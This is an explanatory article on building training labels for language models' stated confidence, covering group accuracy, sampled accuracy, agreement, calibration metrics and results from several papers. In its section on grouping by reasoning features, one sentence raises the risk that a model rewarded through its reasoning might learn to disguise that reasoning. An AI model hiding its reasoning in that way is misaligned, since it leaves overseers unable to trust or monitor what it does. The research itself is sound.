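# How training labels for a language model's stated confidence are built

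## What a confidence label is and how a model learns from it

Stated confidence is the probability, number or word a large language model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra" and then "90%". Stated confidence is useful if answers given at 90% are right about nine times in ten, because a person or a program can then decide which answers to trust and which to check. Models as released rarely achieve this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was similarly concentrated at high values for right and wrong answers.

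One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of the desired output. Here each example contains a question, an answer (usually the model's own) and a confidence label, the number the model should give as its confidence in that answer. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the method with about 10,000 arithmetic questions. It kept GPT-3's own answers, including the mistakes, and put a percentage after each one. Training raises the probability of the label's tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes one at a time. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the training loss only to the confidence tokens. Wang and colleagues train the model on the confidence labels for all responses but on the reasoning only in correct ones,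 so that it learns to give mistakes low confidence without learning to make them.

Researchers have to estimate the number in a confidence label from the model's behaviour. An answer key lists Canberra as the capital of Australia, but no source lists the chance, say 30%, that a particular model will give that answer. That chance depends on the model's weights and on how its answers are sampled.

Bad labels also don't show up during training. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, one on real labels and the other on the same labels shuffled among the questions. Both copies reached a training loss of about 0.11. On new questions, the first copy's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while the second's did no better than chance. Jang and colleagues found that random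 labels roughly doubled the calibration error on grade-school mathematics compared with real labels.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence are correct. A model is perfectly calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives at confidence p are correct, for every value of p. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A model can have either without the other, so papers report several metrics.

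Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Because ECE depends on how papers choose their bins, small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

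AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so it does not measure calibration. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Giving every answer 50% confidence yields a score of 0.25.

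A model that answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.16. If the model instead states 90% for each right answer and 60% for each wrong one, its AUROC rises to 1 and its Brier score improves to 0.08. Its ECE worsens to 0.20, because the answers at 90% are all right and those at 60% are all wrong, but most users would prefer this version because its confidence shows which answers are more likely to be right.

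Fine-tuning can improve one of the two properties while worsening the other. Wang and colleagues trained a model on constructed labels from mathematics problems and tested it on general reasoning. Average ECE fell from 46.94% to 25.49%, which means the model's average confidence came closer to its average accuracy. AUROC also fell, from 65.71% to 61.20%, so the model's confidence became a slightly worse guide to which answers were wrong.

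### Ten samples of one question

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia ten times. The replies vary because the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary sampling draws from those probabilities. Six replies are Sydney (answer A, wrong), three are Canberra (answer B, right) and one is Melbourne (answer C, wrong). Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, also produces Sydney. The common ways of building a label give that greedy answer very different numbers. The last column gives the label that Canberra would get.

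| Construction | What goes into the label | Beside Sydney (A) | Beside Canberra (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of samples with the same meaning as the answer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sampled accuracy | Share of samples that match the answer key | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right-or-wrong | Whether this answer matches the answer key | 0 | 1 |
| Known/unknown, threshold 0.5 | Whether sampled accuracy reaches the threshold | unknown | unknown |
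| Group accuracy | Share of right answers over similar questions, here all capitals | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A judge model, a second language model that marks the answers, can replace the answer key in any row that needs one, but it makes some mistakes.

Group accuracy is high because most capitals are easier than Australia's. Agreement is high because the model makes the same mistake most of the time. More sampling would not fix this, because if the model's real tendency is to give that answer six times in ten, ten thousand samples will still put agreement at about 0.6. Agreement is also the only row that can be calculated without checking the answers, which explains its appeal.

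Papers don't name these labels consistently. Jang and colleagues call their label "self-consistency", but their formula counts the samples that match the reference answer, so it measures sampled accuracy and would give 0.3 in the example. Cacioli uses the same word for the number of correct responses out of ten. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also takes ten samples, but has GPT-4.1 group them by meaning and uses the share in the largest group. This label measures agreement and would be 0.6 in the example.

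From here on, *agreement* means the share of repeated answers that mean the same as a chosen answer, whether or not it is right, and *sampled accuracy* means the share that match the answer key. Cacioli reports that ten-sample self-consistency predicts the correctness of an answer with an AUROC of 0.999. That measure counts correct responses, so nobody could compute it for a question whose answer they did not know. A reader who mistook it for agreement would wrongly conclude that repetition alone exposes nearly every error a model makes.

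### The question or the answer

Sampled accuracy, the known/unknown cut and group accuracy are the same for Sydney and Canberra in the table because all three concern the chance that the model gets this question right. The right-or-wrong label differs because it concerns one particular answer. Agreement also differs between answers, but it measures how often the model repeats them, regardless of whether they are true. Kadavath and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022, separating the probability that a specific sample is correct from the probability that the model knows the answer. They took the true value of the second to be the share of samples that are correct.

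Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, worked out how far apart the two targets lie. Let μ be the chance that a random sample is right, and take it to be exactly 0.3 for the Australian question. The ideal question-level confidence is μ itself. The ideal answer-level confidence is 1 beside Canberra and 0 beside Sydney. The paper proves that, for any set of confidences, the expected Brier score against single answers exceeds the squared error against μ by the variance of correctness:

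expected answer-level Brier score = question-level squared error + μ(1 − μ)

A model that gives a confidence of 30% every time has a question-level error of zero but still scores 0.21 on single answers. A label that is the same for every answer to the question cannot lower that score or help the model rank Canberra above Sydney.

Which target is better depends on the use. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeds, which helps in deciding how much computation to use on it. For one 8-billion-parameter model, predicting from the exact value of μ gave a mean squared error of 0.0005, while predicting from whether a single response was right gave 0.1536. Someone reading the answer "Sydney", however, needs to know whether that particular answer is right, so 30% is too high for them even if it is accurate for the question as a whole.

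Wang and colleagues average the question's sampled accuracy with the outcome for the individual answer. In the example, Sydney would get 0.15 and Canberra 0.65, and the labels would still average 0.3 over the ten samples. With their usual 50 samples per question, this cuts the variance of the labels by more than 73% compared with right-or-wrong labels. However, it also biases the labels, because each one is about halfway between the chance that this answer is right and the average for its question.

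### What training does with imperfect labels

Fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label's tokens. Among inputs that a model cannot tell apart, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that a sufficiently flexible model minimises cross-entropy by predicting the true distribution of targets for each input. This also holds for numbers written as text. Cross-entropy does not account for numerical distance, but *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that models trained with it on digit tokens can fit smooth distributions of numbers.

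The stated confidence therefore depends on how it is read from the model's distribution over labels. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model and it answers 60 correctly. With right-or-wrong labels, 60 training examples are labeled "100%" and 40 are labeled "0%". After good training, the model gives "100%" a probability of 0.6 and "0%" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the most probable label, so the model writes "100%" every time. Averaging the same model's possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, gives 60%, which is correct.

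Lukasik and colleagues show that the most probable value is the best choice if only exact matches count, while the mean is best for squared error and for ranking. On a task of rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, averaging 16 samples instead of decoding greedily raised the ranking score, a metric related to AUROC, from 0.797 to 0.889 for the smallest model and from 0.905 to 0.961 for the largest. But averaging requires token probabilities or several samples, and a user who reads a single greedy reply has neither.

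Cacioli's experiment looks like a clear case of the greedy reading. The labels could take eleven values from 5% to 95%, but Gemma got 84.6% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so most labels were 5% or 95%. On 1,000 new questions, the fine-tuned model, decoded greedily, wrote 5% on 494 and 95% on 498. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%. Discrimination improved, with AUROC rising from 0.554 to 0.774, but both confidence levels were off by more than 17 points.

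Cacioli's earlier, preregistered run did worse. It excluded every question whose most frequent answer was wrong, so almost all the training labels were 95%. The resulting model gave near-maximum confidence to 98.4% of its answers, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Wang and colleagues also started with lopsided labels, 61% of which were exactly 0 or 1, and corrected for this by drawing equal numbers of training responses for each label value.

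The choice of reading matters less when similar questions carry similar labels. Lin and colleagues compared the two readings on their arithmetic model. For questions with several correct answers, the weighted average cut the calibration error of stated percentages from 16.4% to 14.6%. For multiplication and division, it cut the error only from 19.0% to 18.9%, and when the model used words instead of percentages, the average raised it from 10.6% to 13.3%. Their labels were group accuracies, the same number for every question of a type, which probably left little spread to average over. Changing the loss can also make the two readings coincide. *ConfTuner* (2025), by Li, Xiong and colleagues, uses a scoring rule whose minimum puts all the probability on the confidence token nearest the true chance.

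Label errors matter less when they are random, which here means that they average to zero over inputs the model treats alike. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, explain why with a set of unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The estimate with the smallest squared error against the readings is their mean, so noise that doesn't change the mean doesn't change the best estimate. The team also trained networks to clean up grainy photographs using only grainy photographs as targets, and the results were almost as good as with clean targets (31.61 versus 31.63 decibels on their quality measure).

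A right-or-wrong label is an extreme case of such noise. Each label is 0 or 1, but over many samples of the Australian question the labels average 0.3. Wang and colleagues prove the matching result for confidence, which is that any label whose average equals the true chance doesn't change the best prediction, under any loss for which stating the true probability is best. Noisier labels only require more examples. But the averaging helps only if someone reads out the mean. Greedy decoding would return 0, because seven of the ten right-or-wrong labels for the Australian question are 0.

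Systematic errors remain whether the model learns the most frequent label or the mean label. If a model tends to repeat its mistakes on some kind of question, so that agreement is around 0.6 while accuracy is 0.3, then both the most frequent label and the mean are about 0.6. Further training brings the model's stated confidence closer to that wrong number. Lehtinen and colleagues saw an equivalent effect when they covered photographs with random text. A network trained on squared error drifted towards the average colour of the text, because the text had shifted the mean.

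The most frequent value is sometimes a safer reading than the mean. When the same researchers replaced pixels with random colours, the most frequent value stayed close to the true colour even with 90% of the pixels corrupted, while the mean turned grey. If most labels for a kind of question are right and a few are wildly wrong, greedy decoding may well do better than taking the mean.

The errors in group-accuracy labels fall between random and systematic. Across all capitals, a label of 0.7 is right on average, but it is too low for France and too high for Australia. Every question in the group has the same label, so a model can't learn from the labels to treat Australia differently.

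Even with exact labels, a model may learn to predict something other than its accuracy. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The labels had no sampling error because each was the model's own probability of choosing the correct option. On arithmetic, predictions for new kinds of sum tracked true accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 for one model. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on medical topics it had not seen, its confidence correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with the concentration of its answers on one option, which is closely related to agreement. It was strongly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing among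 four options, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

In that study, a small added layer produced the confidence from the model's internal activations, and stated confidence might behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a model trained on sampled accuracy will still behave on unfamiliar subjects much as if it had been trained on agreement. It would learn to doubt "Sydney" only if the training questions included something similar.

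## Accuracy averaged over groups of similar questions

The oldest way to build a confidence label is group accuracy, which labels every question in a group with the share of the group's questions that the model answered correctly. The model only has to answer each question once, but the method needs an answer key and a rule for deciding which questions are similar, and most of its problems come from that rule.

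### Arithmetic sub-tasks

The questions Lin and colleagues used came already grouped, because a program generated them. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks, including addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below a given limit. The tasks divide into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"), and addition alone has 24 sub-tasks. GPT-3's accuracy varies a lot between sub-tasks, and the method depends on this variation.

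Training used only the seven tasks in the addition and subtraction family, which contain 109 sub-tasks. For each sub-task, the team drew 100 random questions, took GPT-3's greedy answers and calculated the percentage that were right. They rounded this down to a whole number and placed it after all 100 answers, including the wrong ones. With 100 questions, the standard error of a label is at most five percentage points.

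A second version replaced percentages with five words, one for each fifth of the scale, and the team scored each word as the midpoint of its interval. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words ranging from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 must have learned each word's meaning from the labels.

The team themselves raised the main objection, that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Some of the labels printed in the paper are too low for this reason. GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the label for that answer is 19%. It also correctly gave 51 as 7 less than 58, with a label of 44%. The method also gives high labels to wrong answers in easy sub-tasks.

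The team then tested the fine-tuned model on two sets of unfamiliar tasks. Multi-answer questions have several right answers ("Name any prime number smaller than 100"). Multiply-divide questions have one right answer and are harder. The comparison included three other sources of confidence:

- The answer logit is the probability that GPT-3, without fine-tuning, gives to its own answer.
- The indirect logit is the probability of the word "True" after the answer, once the team had fine-tuned GPT-3 on right-or-wrong labels for the same training questions.
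- The constant baseline is the single number that scored best on the training set.

The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, and calibration error in percentage points. Lower is better throughout.

| Source of confidence | Brier, Multi-answer | Brier, Multiply-divide | Calibration error, Multi-answer | Calibration error, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage (group labels) | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
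| Stated word (group labels) | 29.0 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |

Training on group labels gave the best results on Multi-answer but did worse than both logit methods on Multiply-divide. The Multi-answer result overstates the advantage because GPT-3 is much more accurate on those questions than on the training questions, so the baseline's constant, chosen on the training set, was far too low. The baseline's scores imply an average accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Always stating those averages would have given Brier scores of about 24.4 and 14.6. The model's stated percentages scored slightly better than this on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide, so they were roughly as useful as knowing the average accuracy on each set.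 That is still useful, since the training data didn't show how difficult these tasks were.

Lin and colleagues also concluded that the fine-tuned GPT-3 would probably state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training labels. When they trained on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% were rare, the calibration error on Multi-answer rose from 16.4 to 40.7 points. Group labels therefore need to cover the whole range of confidence the model will later have to express.

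The labels depend only on the operation, the number of digits and the number format, so a simple rule could reproduce most of them. To test whether GPT-3 had learned more than such a rule, the team fitted a logistic regression to those features, with the same labels as targets. Its Brier score on Multi-answer was 29.7, against 29.0 for the GPT-3 model that stated its confidence in words. On Multiply-divide the gap was wider, 17.7 against 12.7. GPT-3 evidently used something else about the questions, at least for multiplication and division.

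Fitting the labels too closely makes the model's stated confidence less accurate. Suppose a model has 50% accuracy on a sub-task, and it answers one question correctly and another incorrectly. Stating 100% confidence for the first and 0% for the second would be exactly right, but the training loss pushes both numbers towards 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore also tracked the error between the stated confidence and the individual outcomes on the training questions. They stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples, when this error stopped falling, although the loss against the labels was still dropping.

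### Clusters of trivia questions

Most questions don't come sorted into sub-tasks. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) proposed APRICOT, a method that finds the groups automatically. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, placing questions with similar meanings close together. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself, then sorts the vectors into clusters of at least three questions. The label for each question is the answering model's accuracy over that question's cluster.

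APRICOT trains a separate and much smaller model, DeBERTaV3, to predict the label from the question and the answer, rather than teaching the answering model to state its confidence. This suits commercial models that outsiders can reach only through their text output, and it leaves the answers unchanged. The results are therefore evidence about the labels, but only indirect evidence about what a language model would say after training on them. DeBERTaV3 minimises squared error, so it predicts the mean label and avoids the problems of greedy decoding.

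Ulmer and colleagues checked whether the clusters held similar questions. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the average cosine similarity between two questions was 0.70 inside a cluster and 0.00 across clusters. This gap is close to guaranteed because the clustering uses embeddings. Word overlap, a more independent check, was 0.47 inside clusters and 0.08 across them.

The label depends on the answering model being equally accurate on the questions in a cluster, but neither figure shows that it is. One trivia cluster contains three near-identical questions about fluid ounces in a pint and looks ideal. Another groups a question about the number of colours in the rainbow with one about the retinal cells that distinguish wavelengths of light. The CoQA clusters look worse. One consists of variants of "Did she have any children?", a question whose difficulty depends on the passage.

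The cluster labels still worked well. Ulmer and colleagues trained a second version of the small model on whether each individual answer was right. They tested both versions on two answering models, Vicuna v1.5 (open, 7 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each cell shows the result for cluster labels first, then for right-or-wrong labels.

| Answering model and questions | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
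|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

The cluster labels may not account for all of the large difference in ECE. The right-or-wrong version used a cross-entropy loss that gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which pulls predictions away from the true frequencies. AUROC is less sensitive to this weighting, and the cluster labels gave a clearly higher AUROC only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. In that setting, asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence as a percentage gave an ECE of 0.01 but an AUROC of only 0.63. APRICOT was less well calibrated but better at picking out the wrong answers.

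Most of the clusters contained exactly three questions, so the labels bunched at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the question's own outcome made up a third of its label. APRICOT's usual label is thus a right-or-wrong label partly smoothed over two neighbours, whereas Lin and colleagues averaged over 100 questions. Because APRICOT's label still depends partly on whether the particular answer was right, the answer helps to predict it. This probably helps to explain why the small model did better when it was given the answer as well as the question. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, adding the answer raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83.

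### How large a group should be

Three questions and a hundred questions are both defensible, because group labels contain two kinds of error that move in opposite directions. Suppose each question in a group has its own chance of a right answer. Let m be the average of those chances and σ² their variance, and let the label be the accuracy over n questions drawn from the group, each answered once. For a new question from the same group, the expected squared difference between the label and the question's own chance is:

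expected squared label error = σ² + m(1 − m)/n

The second term is sampling noise, and larger groups reduce it. The first term is the real difference between questions that the shared label erases. More questions of the same mixture leave it unchanged, and widening the group to take in less similar questions usually makes it bigger. At one extreme, a group containing a single question gives the right-or-wrong label. At the other, a group containing every question gives one constant. (Greedy answers never vary, so for them a question's "chance" has to mean the share of right answers among questions that look the same to the model.)

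If half the questions in a large group have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half have a 0.1 chance, every label is about 0.5. A model that states 50% each time has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If it learned exact labels instead, its expected score would be 0.09, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either kind of question, and its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The ECE is 0 in both cases, so checking only calibration would not reveal the problem with the group label.

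The missing 0.16 is the variance of the chances, 0.4². *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this kind of loss "grouping loss". It splits the expected score of any set of confidences into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible part due to chance. Under the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true chances among cases with the same confidence. In the example, the three parts are 0, 0.16 and 0.09.

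For this group, dividing the questions correctly matters far more than averaging over many of them. A label from three questions that all have a 0.9 chance has an expected squared error of 0.03, while a label from the mixed group has an expected squared error of at least 0.16, however many questions it includes. If the chances were 0.55 and 0.45, the number of questions would matter more. Sharing one label would then add a squared error of only 0.0025, while basing the label on three questions would add about 0.08 from noise.

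Training somewhat strengthens the case for small groups, because it averages out sampling noise over groups that a model treats alike but can't recover differences that the labels leave out. Groups of three may work even with greedy decoding, where the model states the most frequent label. Suppose a model can't distinguish between many questions that it answers correctly 70% of the time. In groups of three, the label is 67% for 44% of the groups and 100% for 34% of them, so the model says 67%. With right-or-wrong labels it would say 100%. This benefit disappears near the ends of the scale. If the true chance of a correct answer is 90%, nearly three-quarters of the groups have a label of 100%, so the model would say 100% here too.

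Guaranteeing accuracy takes many more marked answers. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) correct a model's existing confidence scores separately within groups of similar questions and answers. They calculated how many marked answers each bin needs to ensure, with high probability and whatever the data look like, that every bin in every group is accurate within ten points. Each bin needs about 300 when there are 1,000 marked answers in total, which leaves room for only three bins, and about 500 when there are 20,000.

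An easier remedy is to use data from the other groups when estimating accuracy in a small one. Manggala and colleagues fit a regression in which each group has its own relation between confidence and accuracy, but the relation for a group with few questions stays close to the overall pattern. In four tests on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, the average calibration error within groups was 0.149 to 0.182 with this method and 0.171 to 0.232 when they estimated each group separately. Fitting one regression to all the groups before the group-by-group step did nearly as well, at 0.160 to 0.181, so having some smoothing seems to matter more than its exact form. The same estimates could serve as confidence labels, although Manggala and colleagues used them to adjust existing confidence scores.

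### The objection that questions in a group differ

Later papers on stated confidence tend to cite group labels as the method to improve on. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that the examples in a group are not all equal. *ConfTuner* makes the stronger objection that using a group's accuracy as the confidence for one question assumes that the questions in the group are equivalent.

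This objection is correct about discrimination but too strong about calibration. In the group with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a stated 50% matches the accuracy exactly, even though the questions are far from equivalent. The assumption that the questions are equivalent matters when someone wants confidence to separate questions within the group. Most uses of stated confidence need that, so the objection is still important.

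Averaging over groups also requires fewer responses per question. Lin and colleagues needed one answer to each of about 10,000 questions. Xu and colleagues sample 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions, or nine million responses, to get a separate label for each question. *ConfTuner* avoids repeated sampling, but only by changing the loss function.

A model may also undo some of the damage, because its input is the question and not the name of the group. "What is 7 less than 58?" and "What is 58 − 7?" belong to different sub-tasks in CalibratedMath. If the second has a higher label, training on both should raise the stated confidence for the first. The size of this effect is hard to judge, since Lin and colleagues report no measure of discrimination within a sub-task, and the main comparison in *ConfTuner* includes no trained method that uses group labels.

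### Groups that follow the model's errors

Questions on the same topic can differ, so topic may be the wrong basis for grouping them. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) allows groups to overlap and to be based on any feature of the question or the answer. A group might come from clustering, or from asking a language model whether a question is ambiguous or needs high-school knowledge. These groups improve confidence scores to the extent that they correlate with whether answers are right.

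*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a decision tree to find the sub-groups, then corrects the confidence scores in each one separately. In one of its examples, ordinary recalibration raised the grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14. Correction by sub-group brought it down to 0.0 and improved the Brier score from 20.27 to 18.98 on a scale of 100. Some grouping loss may remain despite the 0.0, because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues show, any particular division into groups reveals only part of it and leaves differences inside the sub-groups hidden.

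The best evidence on what to group by comes from Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and formed topic groups from embeddings much as APRICOT does. They then corrected the model's confidence scores until they were approximately calibrated within every topic. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, accuracy was 74.7%, close to the average confidence of 76.1%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the remaining 53 responses, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

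Fedorova and colleagues also formed groups from the reasoning itself. A language model answered a fixed list of questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They compared the resulting Brier scores on four sets of questions:

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
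| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Dividing questions by topic helped on all four sets. Dividing responses by how the model had reasoned helped more on three of them, and adding topics to that division changed little except on PopQA. A group-accuracy label could also divide responses by reasoning, so that the computer-security answers above would get about 50% or 91% instead of all getting 75%. Fedorova and colleagues kept their scores out of training because a model rewarded through its reasoning might learn to disguise that reasoning. Supervised labels on fixed responses carry less of that risk, but the experiments don't test whether a model can learn to state the more specific percentages.

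## Accuracy on a single question over repeated samples

Even a carefully chosen group gives different questions the same label. Sampled accuracy avoids this by labeling each question separately. Researchers ask the model the same question k times and use the share of its answers that match the answer key as the label. The variance σ² in the error formula for groups disappears because there is only one question, leaving only the sampling noise. This method requires k answers for each training question instead of one.

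### Predicting the share of correct samples

Kadavath and colleagues trained models on this quantity in 2022. They drew 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and compared each answer with the answer key. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question into the training data with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". Writing c for the model's confidence, the loss for that question is:

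loss = −20 log c − 10 log(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = 20/30, so the copies act like a single label of 67%.

A layer added to the model produced the confidence as a probability, which avoids the problems of greedy decoding. The team also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten, hoping this would adapt better to new tasks. They stopped pursuing this version after early experiments showed no major gains.

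Their 52-billion-parameter model predicted its own accuracy well on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on what the training data included. Each cell in the table below gives AUROC, then the Brier score. The wider training set covered the first four tasks but not GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
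|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model gave low confidence to almost everything in LAMBADA. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the score of at most 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. On arithmetic, it ranked questions very well, but the level of its confidence was wrong. Its Brier score there improved a great deal once the training data included arithmetic.

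More recent models show the same weakness. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to judge whether the evidence so far was enough to answer a question. Each label was the fraction of ten sampled answers that were correct, and the confidence was the probability of the token for "answer now" rather than "seek more information". When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam cases and tested it on real hospital admissions, AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746 but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167, which suggests that ranking carries over to new subjects better than calibration does.

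Models trained this way respond to more than a question's topic. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and their model put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the figure rose to 78%. Li, Shung and Stadie used questions that need three linked paragraphs and showed Qwen3.5-9B only the first two. The model answered correctly 6% of the time, and its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after.

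It is less clear that the models learn something about themselves in particular. In another test, Li, Shung and Stadie trained Qwen3.8-27B on the sampled accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different family. On all three datasets, Qwen predicted Kimi's accuracy at least as well, by Brier score, as Kimi did after training on the same labels. Much of what a model learns from sampled accuracy may therefore be which questions are hard for language models in general.

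### Confidence-supervised fine-tuning

Jang and colleagues used sampled accuracy to train a model to write its confidence as a number. They call the method confidence-supervised fine-tuning, and it has four steps:

1. Sample K complete responses to a question, each with reasoning and a final answer.
2. Extract the final answers and calculate the share that exactly match the reference answer.
3. Turn the share into a whole percentage. (They used K = 10, so it is always a multiple of ten and needs no rounding.)
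4. After a response, ask the model how confident it is in its answer, and train it to reply with the percentage. The loss covers only the confidence tokens and the tags around them.

Despite the paper's term "self-consistency", step 2 requires an answer key, so ten identical wrong answers give a label of 0%.

Jang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on about 750 questions from GSM8K. They tested the models on new GSM8K questions and on two datasets not used in training, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). For comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score the trained model would have had if it had stated its average accuracy on that test set as its confidence for every question. This score is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

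| Model and test set | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Brier, before → after | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.255 → 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.292 → 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.480 → 0.306 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.298 → 0.263 | 0.246 |
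| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.274 → 0.185 | 0.212 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.245 |

Every ECE and Brier score improved, which is a good result for 750 questions. But only Llama, on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, did better than a constant confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. In the other four cases the constant was slightly better, and most of the improvement probably came from the model being less overconfident overall.

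The fine-tuned Llama was about equally well calibrated whether it stated its confidence before or after its reasoning. Jang and colleagues conclude that the stated confidence reflects internal uncertainty and doesn't depend much on seeing the reasoning. The labels may partly explain this. Right and wrong responses to the same question get the same label, the model's sampled accuracy on that question, so this training doesn't teach the model to look for mistakes in the response it has just written.

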